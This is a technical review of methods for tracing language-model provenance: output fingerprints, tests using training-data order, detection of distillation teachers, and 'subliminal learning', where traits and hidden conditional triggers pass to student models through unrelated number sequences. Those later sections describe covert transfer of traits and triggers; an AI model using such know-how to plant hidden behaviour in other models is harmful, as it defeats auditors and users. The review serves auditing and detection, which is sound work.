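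The other methods were tested quite differently, and their error rates vary accordingly. LLMPrint's error rates come from tests on nearly 700 variants of five base models. For each base model, Hu and colleagues optimise 300 prompts and record which of two words the model is more likely to produce after each one. They then sample the suspect model's first word 100 times per prompt and count the prompts for which the same word is more likely. They set the threshold using the scores of models known to be unrelated.

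Hu and colleagues report results by type of modification. Using text alone, LLMPrint identified 87–96% of derivatives that had undergone further training, depending on the base, and 81–98% of quantised ones. The false-positive rate never exceeded 1.5%. The derivatives it missed had often lost much of their general ability; the missed derivatives of one Mistral model scored about 20% lower than it did on standard tests. The hundreds of unrelated suspects for each base all descended from the other four bases, so the low false-positive rate is based on only a few independent comparisons.

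Shao and colleagues tested ZeroPrint on a version of LeafBench with 149 instances, which include changes to instructions and other deployment settings, and allowed about 200 queries per model. At a 1% false-positive rate, no black-box method found more than 37% of related pairs, compared with 63% for REEF.

PhyloLM (2025) builds family trees of models from the similarity of their outputs. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared a measure based on PhyloLM with their own method, which lists each model's 20 most probable next tokens after each of 250 prompts. The score for a prompt is the number of tokens on both models' lists divided by the number of different tokens across the two lists. Two lists with ten tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. The main version of TokenPrint reads a layer near the end of the model, but another version needs only the output probabilities, which some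 commercial services provide in part.

| Method | Access to the suspect | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, tested by Shao and colleagues | Text | LeafBench, 149 instances | AUC 0.63; missed 75% of related pairs at 1% false positives |
| ZeroPrint | Text | LeafBench, 149 instances | AUC 0.72; missed 63% at 1% false positives |
| LLMPrint | Text; token probabilities help | 693 variants of five base models | Missed 2–19% of derivatives; false positives 0–1.5% |
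| Measure based on PhyloLM, tested by Wu and colleagues | Token probabilities | 26 models | AUC 0.77 |
| TokenPrint, output version | The most probable tokens | The same 26 models | AUC 0.94 |

The last two AUCs measure how well a method separates pairs in the same lineage group from other pairs. Such a group can include models of different sizes that share no weights, such as the Pythia research models, so these AUCs do not measure descent alone. TokenPrint was also better at producing a shortlist of possible parents than at identifying the right one. When Wu and colleagues used it to look for the base models of five distilled DeepSeek models among 33 candidates, it ranked the right base first in one case and second in the other four, usually behind a close relative such as the instruction-tuned version of the same base.

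### What a positive result is worth

The chance that two matching models are really related depends on how common related pairs are. Suppose 5% of pairs are related, and the test has Stemma's rates of 87.8% for related pairs and 1% for unrelated ones. The probability that a matching pair is related is then

(0.05 × 0.878) / (0.05 × 0.878 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.82

If only 1% of pairs were related, the probability would fall to 47%. If other evidence, such as a matching tokenizer, had already raised the probability to 50%, a match would raise it to 99%.

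The false-positive rate also depends on which unrelated models the investigators compare. A 1% rate allowed up to six false matches among Stemma's 672 unrelated pairs. Three of the seven families were Qwen models, with similar architectures and training recipes, and 96 of the unrelated pairs matched models from two different Qwen families. If all six false matches were among those 96, the rate for such pairs would be about 6%, and the 82% would drop to about 44%. The paper doesn't report a separate rate for these pairs.

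If none of the 45 pairs among the ten assistants are related, a 1% false-positive rate produces 0.45 false matches on average (45 × 0.01). If the 45 results were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 36%. Correcting for 45 comparisons would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per pair. The Stemma experiment can't establish a threshold that strict, because even one false match in 672 pairs is a rate of 0.15%.

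If the auditors suspect a particular open model, they can avoid much of this by comparing each assistant only with that model. Ten comparisons would produce 0.1 false matches on average. The auditors would also need only one fingerprint, which takes about five minutes to build, and no company would have to reveal its assistant's token probabilities.

### Independent models that look like relatives

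These calculations treat every unrelated pair as equally likely to match, but unrelated models are much more likely to match if they learned from the same text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with two Pythia models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, trained in separate runs. One learned from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and the other from the Pile with duplicate documents removed.

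When the researchers applied Nikolić and colleagues' similarity measure, the two independent models gave the same next token on 79.8% of prompts. A model that was derived from the first by fine-tuning on software documentation matched it on only 77.1%, and ten control models from other developers matched it on 49–65%. The z-test would therefore have classified the independent models as related (p ≈ 0.00001).

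The z-test is calculated correctly, but its null hypothesis is about similarity rather than descent. A tiny p-value means that the two models would very probably still be more alike than the controls on a new sample of prompts. It doesn't give the probability that two independent models would be this alike. The prompts in this experiment came from the Pile, which both models were trained on, and that may have increased their agreement. However, two other Pythia models agreed on 62% of Nikolić and colleagues' own prompts, almost twice the average for pretrained models.

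TokenPrint gave a similar result. Three pairs of Pythia models with the same training data but no shared weights averaged a score of 0.48. Three distilled DeepSeek models averaged 0.39 with the base models that supplied their weights, and pairs without a documented relationship averaged 0.22. The first two averages come from three pairs each, so their order is uncertain, and correcting for shared vocabulary made them nearly equal (0.35 and 0.33). The distilled models had also changed a lot in training, whereas an ordinary instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored 0.81 with its base.

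A very high score may therefore still point to descent, but lightly related models and independent models trained on the same data both score in the middle of the range, so no single threshold can separate them. To set a fair baseline, investigators would need models that share the source's training data but not its weights, and few developers release such models.

Stemma may be less vulnerable, because it ignores mistakes that the background model shares. But the background model, Phi-3.5-mini, was not trained on the same data as the source. If a false statement in the source's data caused one of its unusual mistakes, another model trained on that data could make the same mistake and appear to be a relative. A background model trained on the same data from different starting weights would let Stemma ignore many such mistakes. Until someone tests this, high Stemma scores among the ten assistants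 would justify looking for an upstream cause but would not show whether it lies in shared weights or shared text.

### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by testing for something that two training runs on the same text would not normally share. Developers usually shuffle their documents before training. A model remembers documents from late in training slightly better than earlier ones, because later training partly overwrites what came before. The finished model therefore retains a faint trace of the order, and its derivatives inherit it. (A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which traces of older writing remain.)

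The investigators take a sample of the source's training documents and record the position tᵢ at which each document xᵢ appeared. They then obtain the probability that the suspect gives to each document and compute the rank correlation

φ = ρ(log P(xᵢ), tᵢ)

If the suspect descends from the source, φ should be slightly positive. Some documents are easier to predict than others for any model, which adds a lot of noise. To reduce this noise, the researchers divide the suspect's probability by that of an independent reference model, preferably one of similar ability trained on similar text.

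The p-value is exact for much the same reason as in the weight test that shuffles hidden units. If the suspect is independent of the source's training run, it may predict some documents better than others, and may even have trained on all of them, but its performance on each document doesn't depend on the random order in which the source trained on them. Every order was equally likely, so shuffling the order shows how often chance would produce a correlation at least as high as the real one.

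Real correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many documents. With a million documents, chance correlations are usually around 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001. A correlation of 0.006 would then be six standard deviations above zero, with a p-value of about one in a billion. As in the weight test, a standard formula replaces the shuffling.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 fine-tuned Pythia models and 12 models from the OLMo family, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also publishes its training data. The OLMo models all had p-values below 10⁻⁴, and most were below 10⁻¹³. All but four of the Pythia derivatives had p-values of 10⁻⁸ or lower. The four exceptions were derived from the smallest Pythia models in the test. Further training had badly damaged three of these derivatives' ability to predict ordinary text, and two showed no sign of their origin (p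 = 0.33 and 0.64).

The test also passed the control that the similarity measures failed. A Pythia model trained on the same text with a different random seed had p-values between 0.54 and 0.85. Models from other families gave no false matches either. The researchers also found an apparent labelling error. According to its documentation, one Pythia model had trained on the version of the Pile without duplicates, but its probabilities showed no correlation with the order of that version (p = 0.91) and correlated strongly with the order of the full Pile (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

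Two models can match without sharing weights. Developers sometimes train several models on the same documents in the same order, as the K2 team did with two of its models. The test would probably link such models even though they started from different random weights. A student model trained on the source's outputs might also pick up traces of the training order, but the experiments did not include this case.

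The test's main requirement is a record of the training order, which most developers keep secret. A developer can run the test privately on a suspect model, but outsiders would have to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only some documents, such as those from Wikipedia, so that others can check it. A random sample of documents is enough for an exact p-value, as long as the developer shuffled the documents.

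The test also requires the probability that the suspect model assigns to a given text. If a service returns only text, investigators can instead ask it to continue the opening of each document and count how often it produces the correct next token. One attempt on each of 3 million documents gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B. The researchers estimate that a test on 64 million tokens would have cost about $180 at the May 2025 price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

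If the maker of a suspected base model cooperated, the auditors could in principle test all ten assistants this way for about $1,800, without seeing any company's weights. They would first have to check whether the test works through a chat template, because the experiments used bare text and a change of format left Model Provenance Testing little better than chance.

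## Identifying the teacher of a distilled model

Two models that share neither weights nor web documents can still have a common source if their developers trained both on a third model's answers. For example, DeepSeek's distilled versions of Qwen and Llama could both have learned a habit from its reasoning model R1, even though a weight test would correctly find that they started from independent random weights.

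In this kind of distillation, the student is trained on prompts paired with the teacher's answers, and training raises the probability of every token in those answers, including stock phrases. The student can therefore pick up the teacher's phrasing, layout and reasoning habits along with the ability to solve the problem. Weight tests, like SELF, miss this influence and link the student only to its base, because none of the teacher's weights end up in the student. If the ten assistants had different bases but learned their odd direction from one teacher, each would have formed its own version of that direction, and the raw coordinates would not match.

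### The accusations against six Chinese companies

Distillation between companies may be very common. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the company behind Ox Alpha, according to AFP's *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the agencies allege the companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, in millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

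China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said the United States wanted a monopoly of the AI industry (Associated Press, 2026). It added that companies around the world, including American ones, use distillation. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance (The Next Web, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). When US officials earlier accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, the Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said distillation was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET). These two claims are compatible, because developers also distil their own models and openly published ones.

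Companies that sell access to models detect distillation mainly from their own records, such as request metadata and linked IP addresses. Outsiders can't check these records, which at best show that someone collected a model's answers. To find out whether a particular model was trained on those answers, investigators have to examine that model.

### Comparing a student with an earlier checkpoint

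An obvious test is to measure how probable the suspected student finds each candidate teacher's text. This works badly, because some teachers write text that any model can predict easily. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with a reference model, ideally an earlier checkpoint of the student from before the distillation. Each candidate teacher answers the same prompts, and each answer y gets the score

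f = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y)

Here ℓ_S is the student's loss on y, defined as the negative average natural logarithm of the probability it gives each token, and ℓ_R is the reference model's loss on the same text. A high score means the text became more predictable between the reference checkpoint and the student checkpoint. The candidate with the highest average score is the most likely teacher.

Suppose teacher A's answers have a loss of 0.50 under the student and 0.55 under the reference, while teacher B's have losses of 0.90 and 1.20. Subtracting the student's loss from the reference's gives a score of 0.05 for A and 0.30 for B. Training raised the typical probability of A's tokens by 5% and that of B's by 35%, which points to B. A test that used only the student's probabilities would choose A, because the student gives A's tokens a typical probability of 0.61 and B's 0.41.

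To test the method, the researchers distilled three teachers (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B) into four small base models, using two sets of mainly mathematical prompts. They kept the 19 of the 24 resulting students that had improved at mathematics. They then added Gemma-3-27B, which had taught none of the students, as a fourth candidate teacher, and tested each student with prompts from the set it had not trained on.

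The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students. Without the reference, raw likelihood was right for only two, fewer than expected from guessing among four candidates. The teacher's trace also appeared early in training. In a separate experiment with one base model, 32 answers from a teacher were enough to identify it, and this held for all three teachers. With prompts about programming, the method still identified the right teacher for all 19 students, so investigators don't need to know what the developer asked the teacher.

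These methods need a good reference model. The method failed completely on a Llama student of GPT-OSS when the researchers replaced the instruction-tuned reference with a plain pretrained Llama model. Unusual instructions to the teacher also caused failures. When the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B answer in a special format that changed its style, the method identified it as the teacher of only two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers a few of the student's own answers, so that they would imitate its style, raised this to three.

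Rawat and colleagues also tested the method on seven public models that their developers say were trained on R1's text. Six were DeepSeek's own distilled models, and the seventh was s1.1-32B. The method correctly identified R1 as the teacher from ten candidates for all seven models. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method identified R1 for none of them. This is a serious limitation because companies such as OpenAI show users only a summary of some models' reasoning.

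### When the true teacher may be missing

The p-values for these identifications are extremely small. If the four candidates were ranked at random, the true teacher would come first on about a quarter of the prompts. For some students it came first on all 200, which would happen by chance with probability (1/4)²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹. The weakest result among the 19 students had a p-value of 3.5 × 10⁻⁷¹. But these p-values only rule out a random ranking. If the true teacher isn't on the list, the candidate that writes most like it may come first on nearly every prompt.

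The researchers therefore developed a stricter rule for deciding whether any candidate taught the student. On both sets of prompts, the same candidate must have the highest average score and beat the runner-up by significantly more than a threshold. They set the threshold using other students with known teachers, and corrected the p-values to account for picking the best of several candidates.

The rule found the teacher for all 12 students of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS, which write out their reasoning, but for only one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B, which does not. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, the rule never named a wrong one as long as the students used to set the threshold included some of that teacher's. When they included none, the rule named a wrong teacher for five of the 19 students. An investigator would also have no such students for setting the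 threshold if nobody had studied the suspected teacher in this way.

The researchers measured the false-positive rate only on distilled students whose teachers they had removed from the list. They didn't test how often the rule would name a teacher for a model that never had one, and some of the ten assistants may be such models.

### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows the answer.

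| Suspected student | Reference | Candidates ranked highest | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1, by a wide margin | Similar reasoning training might also bring the two models' text closer |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview | The reference is a much older and smaller model |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | GPT-2 XL | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview | No suitable reference exists |

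The case that R1 was the teacher is strongest for QwQ. Alibaba released a preview of QwQ in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Alibaba released the final QwQ in March, so the final model could have been trained on R1's output. The reference is also a close relative of the student. The main alternative explanation is that Alibaba used reinforcement learning to teach QwQ to reason at length, which made its text more like R1's. Ruling that out would require a control model that learned to reason without a teacher.

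For the other two models, the researchers added a test for traces of o1, which uses unusual typographic characters more often than other models do. They replaced each of these characters in o1's answers with a plain code such as \u2022 and measured how much this lowered the score. The score dropped by 0.057 to 0.073 in four students they had trained on o1's text, and by at most 0.037 in nine models not expected to have learned from o1.

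The drop was 0.94 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.83 for GPT-OSS-120B, more than ten times as large as in the known students. These large drops may be due to heavy exposure to o1's text or to the use of old reference models. With the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as the reference, the drop for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.32. GPT-OSS-20B is a better match in age and design, but it could have learned from the same teacher, which would hide part of the effect.

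The ranking for GPT-OSS seems to suggest that OpenAI trained it on Chinese models' answers. Rawat and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and GPT-OSS all learned from o1. In that case R1 and QwQ would rank high because they write out the kind of reasoning that o1 hides. OpenAI could have trained GPT-OSS on o1's full reasoning, since developers can train on their own models' outputs. The researchers call all three results preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the work, so replication by a group without ties to any of these companies would be valuable.

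### Working from text alone

The reference-based method needs an old checkpoint and the probabilities that the student assigns to someone else's text. Investigators of a commercial assistant will often have neither. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that needs only the answers of the student and the candidate teachers.

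SCOUT replaces each word with its grammatical type, such as noun or verb, keeps the punctuation, and counts sequences of three to five of these labels. These counts capture habits of style regardless of subject. For example, Llama-3.3-70B writes headings such as "## Step 1", Qwen3-8B repeatedly writes "let me", and GPT-OSS-120B drops words, leaving fragments such as "Need third". SCOUT averages each candidate's counts over all prompts to form its profile. It then discards the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates and measures the distance d between the student's answers and each profile.

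A raw distance can mislead, because some candidates write in a style close to everyone's. SCOUT therefore computes

Z = (d − μ) / σ

where μ is the average distance of the other candidates from the same profile and σ is the spread of those distances. Suppose the student is 0.30 from teacher A and 0.35 from teacher B. If the other candidates average 0.32 from A with a spread of 0.05, A's score is −0.4. If they average 0.50 from B with a spread of 0.10, B's score is −1.5. SCOUT chooses B, the lowest score, although A is closer in raw distance. If the gap between the best two scores is below a threshold, it names nobody.

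Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models that other developers had made by further training two of DeepSeek's distilled models. Ten of the 12 received no more R1 text in that training. SCOUT chose R1 from ten candidate teachers for all 12, on two sets of mathematical prompts and two sets of ordinary conversation. It did not choose R1 for the two Qwen models DeepSeek had started from. The researchers also ran Rawat and colleagues' method, which did well on mathematics if it had the right reference.

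| Test by Jang and colleagues | Reference-based method | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| 12 further-trained models, mathematical prompts | 12 correct; 3 if the reference was itself already distilled | 12 correct |
| The same models, conversation prompts | 0 and 4 correct on the two sets | 12 correct on both |
| 19 new students, mathematics | Found 11; named a wrong teacher for 3 when the true one was missing | Found 18; no wrong names |
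| 19 new students, conversation | Found 13; wrong names for 5 | Found 15; no wrong names |
| 7 models trained on R1's text, with R1's other students among the candidates | 6 correct | 1 correct |

The drop from 12 to 3 shows how much the result depends on the reference. If the earlier checkpoint has already learned from the teacher, comparing against it removes the effect investigators are looking for. SCOUT avoids this problem. It named no wrong teacher for any of the 19 students, which is encouraging but still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 15%.

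SCOUT can fail when the list of candidates includes close relatives of the teacher, or when the student was later trained on a different teacher's answers. When Jang and colleagues added six other models trained on R1's text to the list, SCOUT correctly identified R1 as the teacher of only one of seven students, compared with all seven before. They also trained distilled students on 800 answers from a second teacher. After 80 of these answers, SCOUT picked the second teacher for 29 of 36 students, and after 200 it did so for all of them. In a similar experiment with 18 students, they removed the second teacher from the list, and SCOUT ranked the original teacher first for only six, as would be expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates.

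Better analysis of the text can't fully overcome this. Jang and colleagues show that if two training histories lead to similar answers, any test of those answers has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each history) of at most

(1 + TV) / 2

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the two histories produce identical distributions of answers and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. At a TV of 0.2, no test could be right more than 60% of the time. Failing to find a teacher is therefore weak evidence that a model never had one.

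### A method for image models

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a different approach for image classifiers and image generators. The investigator needs the student's weights and the ability to query the candidate teachers, but no training data. For classifiers, the method trains a generator to make artificial images that the student classifies with confidence. It also trains the generator so that these images produce the same averages and spreads inside the student that the student stored when it trained on real pictures. It then compares the student's outputs on these images with each teacher's and names the teacher that matches best. For image generators, it compares the pictures that the models produce from an empty prompt.

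Shi and colleagues report accuracy gains over the best earlier methods of 59.6% and 71.2% on two standard image collections, and 20% for image generators. They did not test language models, which normally don't store the averages that the classifier version relies on. A version for language models would need another way to generate revealing prompts from the weights.

### Several teachers, and teachers with teachers

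Rawat and colleagues designed and tested their method for a student that learned from one teacher in its last stage of training. Many real models don't fit this description. The K2 team used at least four teachers at different stages, and the US agencies allege that Chinese companies drew on four American model families. Some evidence suggests that a model can keep traces of more than one teacher. Jang and colleagues found that the style of Dream-7B, whose training data included answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had moved towards both, but they already knew which two models to look for. Nobody has tested which teacher these methods would identify if one model wrote the answers and another rewrote them before training.

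A teacher model may itself have been distilled from another model. If R1 learned from o1, and QwQ then learned from R1, a quirk that began in o1 could reach QwQ through text that o1 did not generate. A test that correctly identified R1 as QwQ's teacher would lead investigators to the wrong origin. They would have to repeat the search with R1 as the student, and each step would need its own reference checkpoint and list of candidate teachers.

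Even correctly identifying the teacher doesn't show that the anomaly came from it. Students don't inherit all of a teacher's traits, and Yu and colleagues found that models trained on DeepSeek's answers did not acquire its censorship. A popular teacher may also have taught most of the assistants on the market, so the auditors would need to check whether assistants without the anomaly had the same teacher.

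If SCOUT linked the ten assistants to one open model, the auditors could first look for the direction in that model. They could then train several copies of an unrelated small model on the suspected teacher's answers, and other copies on a different teacher's answers to the same prompts. If the direction appeared only in the copies trained on the suspected teacher's answers, that would be much better evidence than a match in style. Searching the answers for visible signs of the anomaly could not replace this test, because some traits can pass to a student through data that seems unrelated to them.

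## Traits that pass between models through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by stating in its hidden instructions that it loves owls. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, then discard any badly formatted replies. They train a student model on the remaining sequences, often 10,000 of them, and ask it to name its favourite animal. If the trait has passed on, the student names owls more often than it did before training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) states that Cloud's team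 found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B.

More complicated traits can also pass between models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students that learned only from its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none of the others. These students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than the numbers alone. Students trained on just the numbers needed 50 times as much data and showed a weaker effect. The ten assistants' suspicious direction also depends on a condition in the prompt, so they could in principle have acquired it from data that nobody would think to search.

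### Why shared starting weights should matter

Cloud's team explained the effect by the starting weights that teacher and student have in common. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, sets out a version of the argument. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs on any input differ from the untrained student's by about JΔ. The student then adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference, and its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

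Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, but never against it. This holds for any input, so the training inputs can be lists of numbers or even random noise.

In a small example, a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. Teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0), and training moves the teacher to (1, 2). On the input (1, 1), the teacher outputs 3 and the student outputs 0, so a training step to match the teacher moves the student in proportion to (3, 3). The dot product of (3, 3) with the teacher's change, (1, 2), is 9, the square of the difference between their outputs. If the student had started at (3, 3) instead, it would output 6, and its step would be proportional to (−3, −3), against the teacher's change.

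Madl reproduced this transfer in a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has extra, meaningless outputs. One copy of the network, the teacher, learned the digits. Another, the student, had the same starting weights and learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. In one version, the student recognised 82.5% of digits without having trained on any. When the teacher had different starting weights, the student did no better than guessing.

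Early results with language models fitted this explanation. The owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in both directions and concluded that none had transferred. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. Training a Qwen student on those answers raised its counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%. Nvidia's Nemotron, trained on the same answers, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control, though it reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

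Traits can pass between models that don't share a base model, as a large set of experiments showed in October 2026. A month later, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), which reported a much smaller set of experiments, still described a shared base as a requirement. If it were one, investigators could use transfer to test whether a suspect model descends from a particular base. They would give the base model a harmless preference, have it write numbers, and train the suspect on those numbers to see whether it acquired the preference. They would need permission to fine-tune the suspect, which some companies sell, but they would not need its weights.

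### Changing one factor at a time

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models whose developers had repeated pretraining with particular factors changed. The PolyPythia suite includes versions of Pythia-160M (160 million weights) that have the same starting weights but saw their training text in a different order, and others that differ in both. Tang and colleagues trained their own models to get pairs that differed only in starting weights. They also used OLMo models with a billion weights, which the DataDecide project had trained on three different collections of text.

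Each teacher learned its preference from 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", completed with the chosen animal. It then generated number sequences, and students trained on 10,000 of them. Control students trained on numbers from the same base model without the preference. The researchers measured the probability each student assigned to the animal as the next word in 50 new sentences, then subtracted the matching control's probability to get the gain. For most pairs of base models, they combined ten teachers with 30 to 56 training settings.

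They then counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control for that pair of base models. The gains below are in percentage points and cover only those students.

| Teacher's and student's base models | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
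| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

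To estimate how many students would beat every control by chance, Tang and colleagues shuffled the labels that marked which runs were controls 20,000 times. For Pythia pairs that share neither starting weights nor data order, chance would rarely produce more than 586 such students out of 26,879 (about 2%), but the actual number was 5,010. Every row in the table had a p-value of 0.00005, the lowest possible with that many shuffles. Transfer therefore does not require the same starting weights, data order, text, size or architecture.

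Shared starting weights still made a difference in Pythia, but the medians of 6.0 with shared weights and 0.8 without them overstate it, because dogs make up 55% of the runs in the first group and only 25% in the second. Dogs were the preference that passed most strongly between different models. For dogs alone, the medians are 10.4 with shared weights and 5.6 without, and the shares of students that scored above every control are 54% and 14%.

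In OLMo, shared starting weights did not help more than shared text. The 48% for pairs with the same text is higher than the 37% for pairs with the same starting weights, but Tang and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the three types of mismatched pair. The results may differ from Pythia's because all the PolyPythia models learned from the same text in different orders, and the influence of starting weights may survive a change of order but not a change of text. This explanation is a guess, since the OLMo experiments also used a different animal, the elephant, and other training settings.

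The strong transfer in the same-model rows seems to require the same final weights, not just the same training setup. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with its original starting weights, data order and version of the training code, but on 8 processors instead of 32. Small rounding differences can accumulate over such a run. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders.

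### What the numbers carry

To find out how a list of numbers can carry a preference, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies. They then took number sequences from the unbiased base model and replaced every number with a random draw that followed those frequencies. The new sequences had no meaningful order and no connection with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, students gave "dog" a probability of 0.730 after training on the teacher's real sequences, 0.459 after the artificial ones and 0.011 after the control sequences. The artificial sequences therefore kept

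(0.459 − 0.011) / (0.730 − 0.011) ≈ 62%

of the effect. Across four animals and three Pythia models, the figure ranged from 40% to 92%. When the researchers reassigned the same frequencies to other numbers of equal length, the effect nearly vanished in five of six comparisons, so it matters which numbers are common.

The 62% figure somewhat overstates how much of the effect number frequencies alone convey, because the artificial replies contained about ten numbers each, while these teachers' real replies contained little more than one. With a single random number per reply, 29% of the effect remained. In four OLMo models, the longer artificial sequences kept only 5% to 36% of the effect. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, including GPT-4.1 nano, shuffling the teacher's numbers among its replies removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in those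 models.

Madl's experiments suggest how a preference might pass between independently initialised models. A language model has an output vector for every token, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. Madl gave a teacher a preference for the word "seven" and trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities for every token except that one. The student learned to favour "eight", "nine" and "six". Because their vectors overlap with the vector for "seven", the probability of "seven" rose too, from below 0.0001 to about 0.5. The effect disappeared when Madl removed the overlap. Models that learn from similar text develop similar relations between words, so the effect does not depend on the starting weights. It was much weaker in number sequences, so it probably explains only part of what Tang and colleagues found.

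Developers who have a teacher's weights can also train a student on the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities. Tang and colleagues tried this on text that the students wrote themselves, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The models included Pythia models of several sizes, an OLMo model from AMD, and two generations of Qwen. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student's preference grew more when it learned from the other model than when it learned from a teacher with its own base. Transfer of this kind is therefore almost no evidence of descent. However, the probabilities included those of the animal's name. In one test, removing animal names from the comparison left almost no transfer from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model, while some transfer remained when teacher and student had the same base.

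### How much a transfer reveals about descent

The Pythia results show how far a successful transfer should change an investigator's mind. Suppose 5% of suspects have the same base as the teacher, and the suspect beats every control. With rates of 97% for the same base and 19% for unrelated models, the probability of a common base rises only to

(0.05 × 0.97) / (0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.19) ≈ 21%

A large gain is much stronger evidence of a match. About half of same-model runs gained more than 35 points, compared with fewer than 1% of runs between unrelated models. A gain that large would raise the probability of a match to at least 73%. But it wouldn't be proof, since one unrelated pair produced a gain of 61 points. A 35-point cut-off would also miss nearly every true match in OLMo, where the median same-model gain was 9.6 points.

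The test is much worse at detecting more distant relationships. For runs with the same settings, Tang and colleagues' results give an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98 for separating same-model pairs from unrelated ones in Pythia, but only 0.63 to 0.74 for detecting shared starting weights when the data order differs. In OLMo, with different text, the AUC is 0.46, no better than guessing. Investigators who have both models' weights should use the exact tests of initialisation instead.

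A failed transfer is also hard to interpret, because some models transmit preferences well but acquire them poorly, or the reverse. Investigators should test both directions and check that each model can pass a preference to a copy of itself. The training method also affects whether a trait transfers. Hu, Koyejo and Potts recovered the teacher's trait from number sequences that had left a student unchanged. When they trained only the part of the student that converts tokens into vectors, some models that had shown no effect acquired the trait.

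A successful transfer may not reproduce the teacher's exact trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared how much a student's probability of giving each of 30 related answers grew. In 75% of 900 cases, at least one other answer gained more probability than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. Two assistants with slightly different oddities may therefore have learned them from the same teacher.

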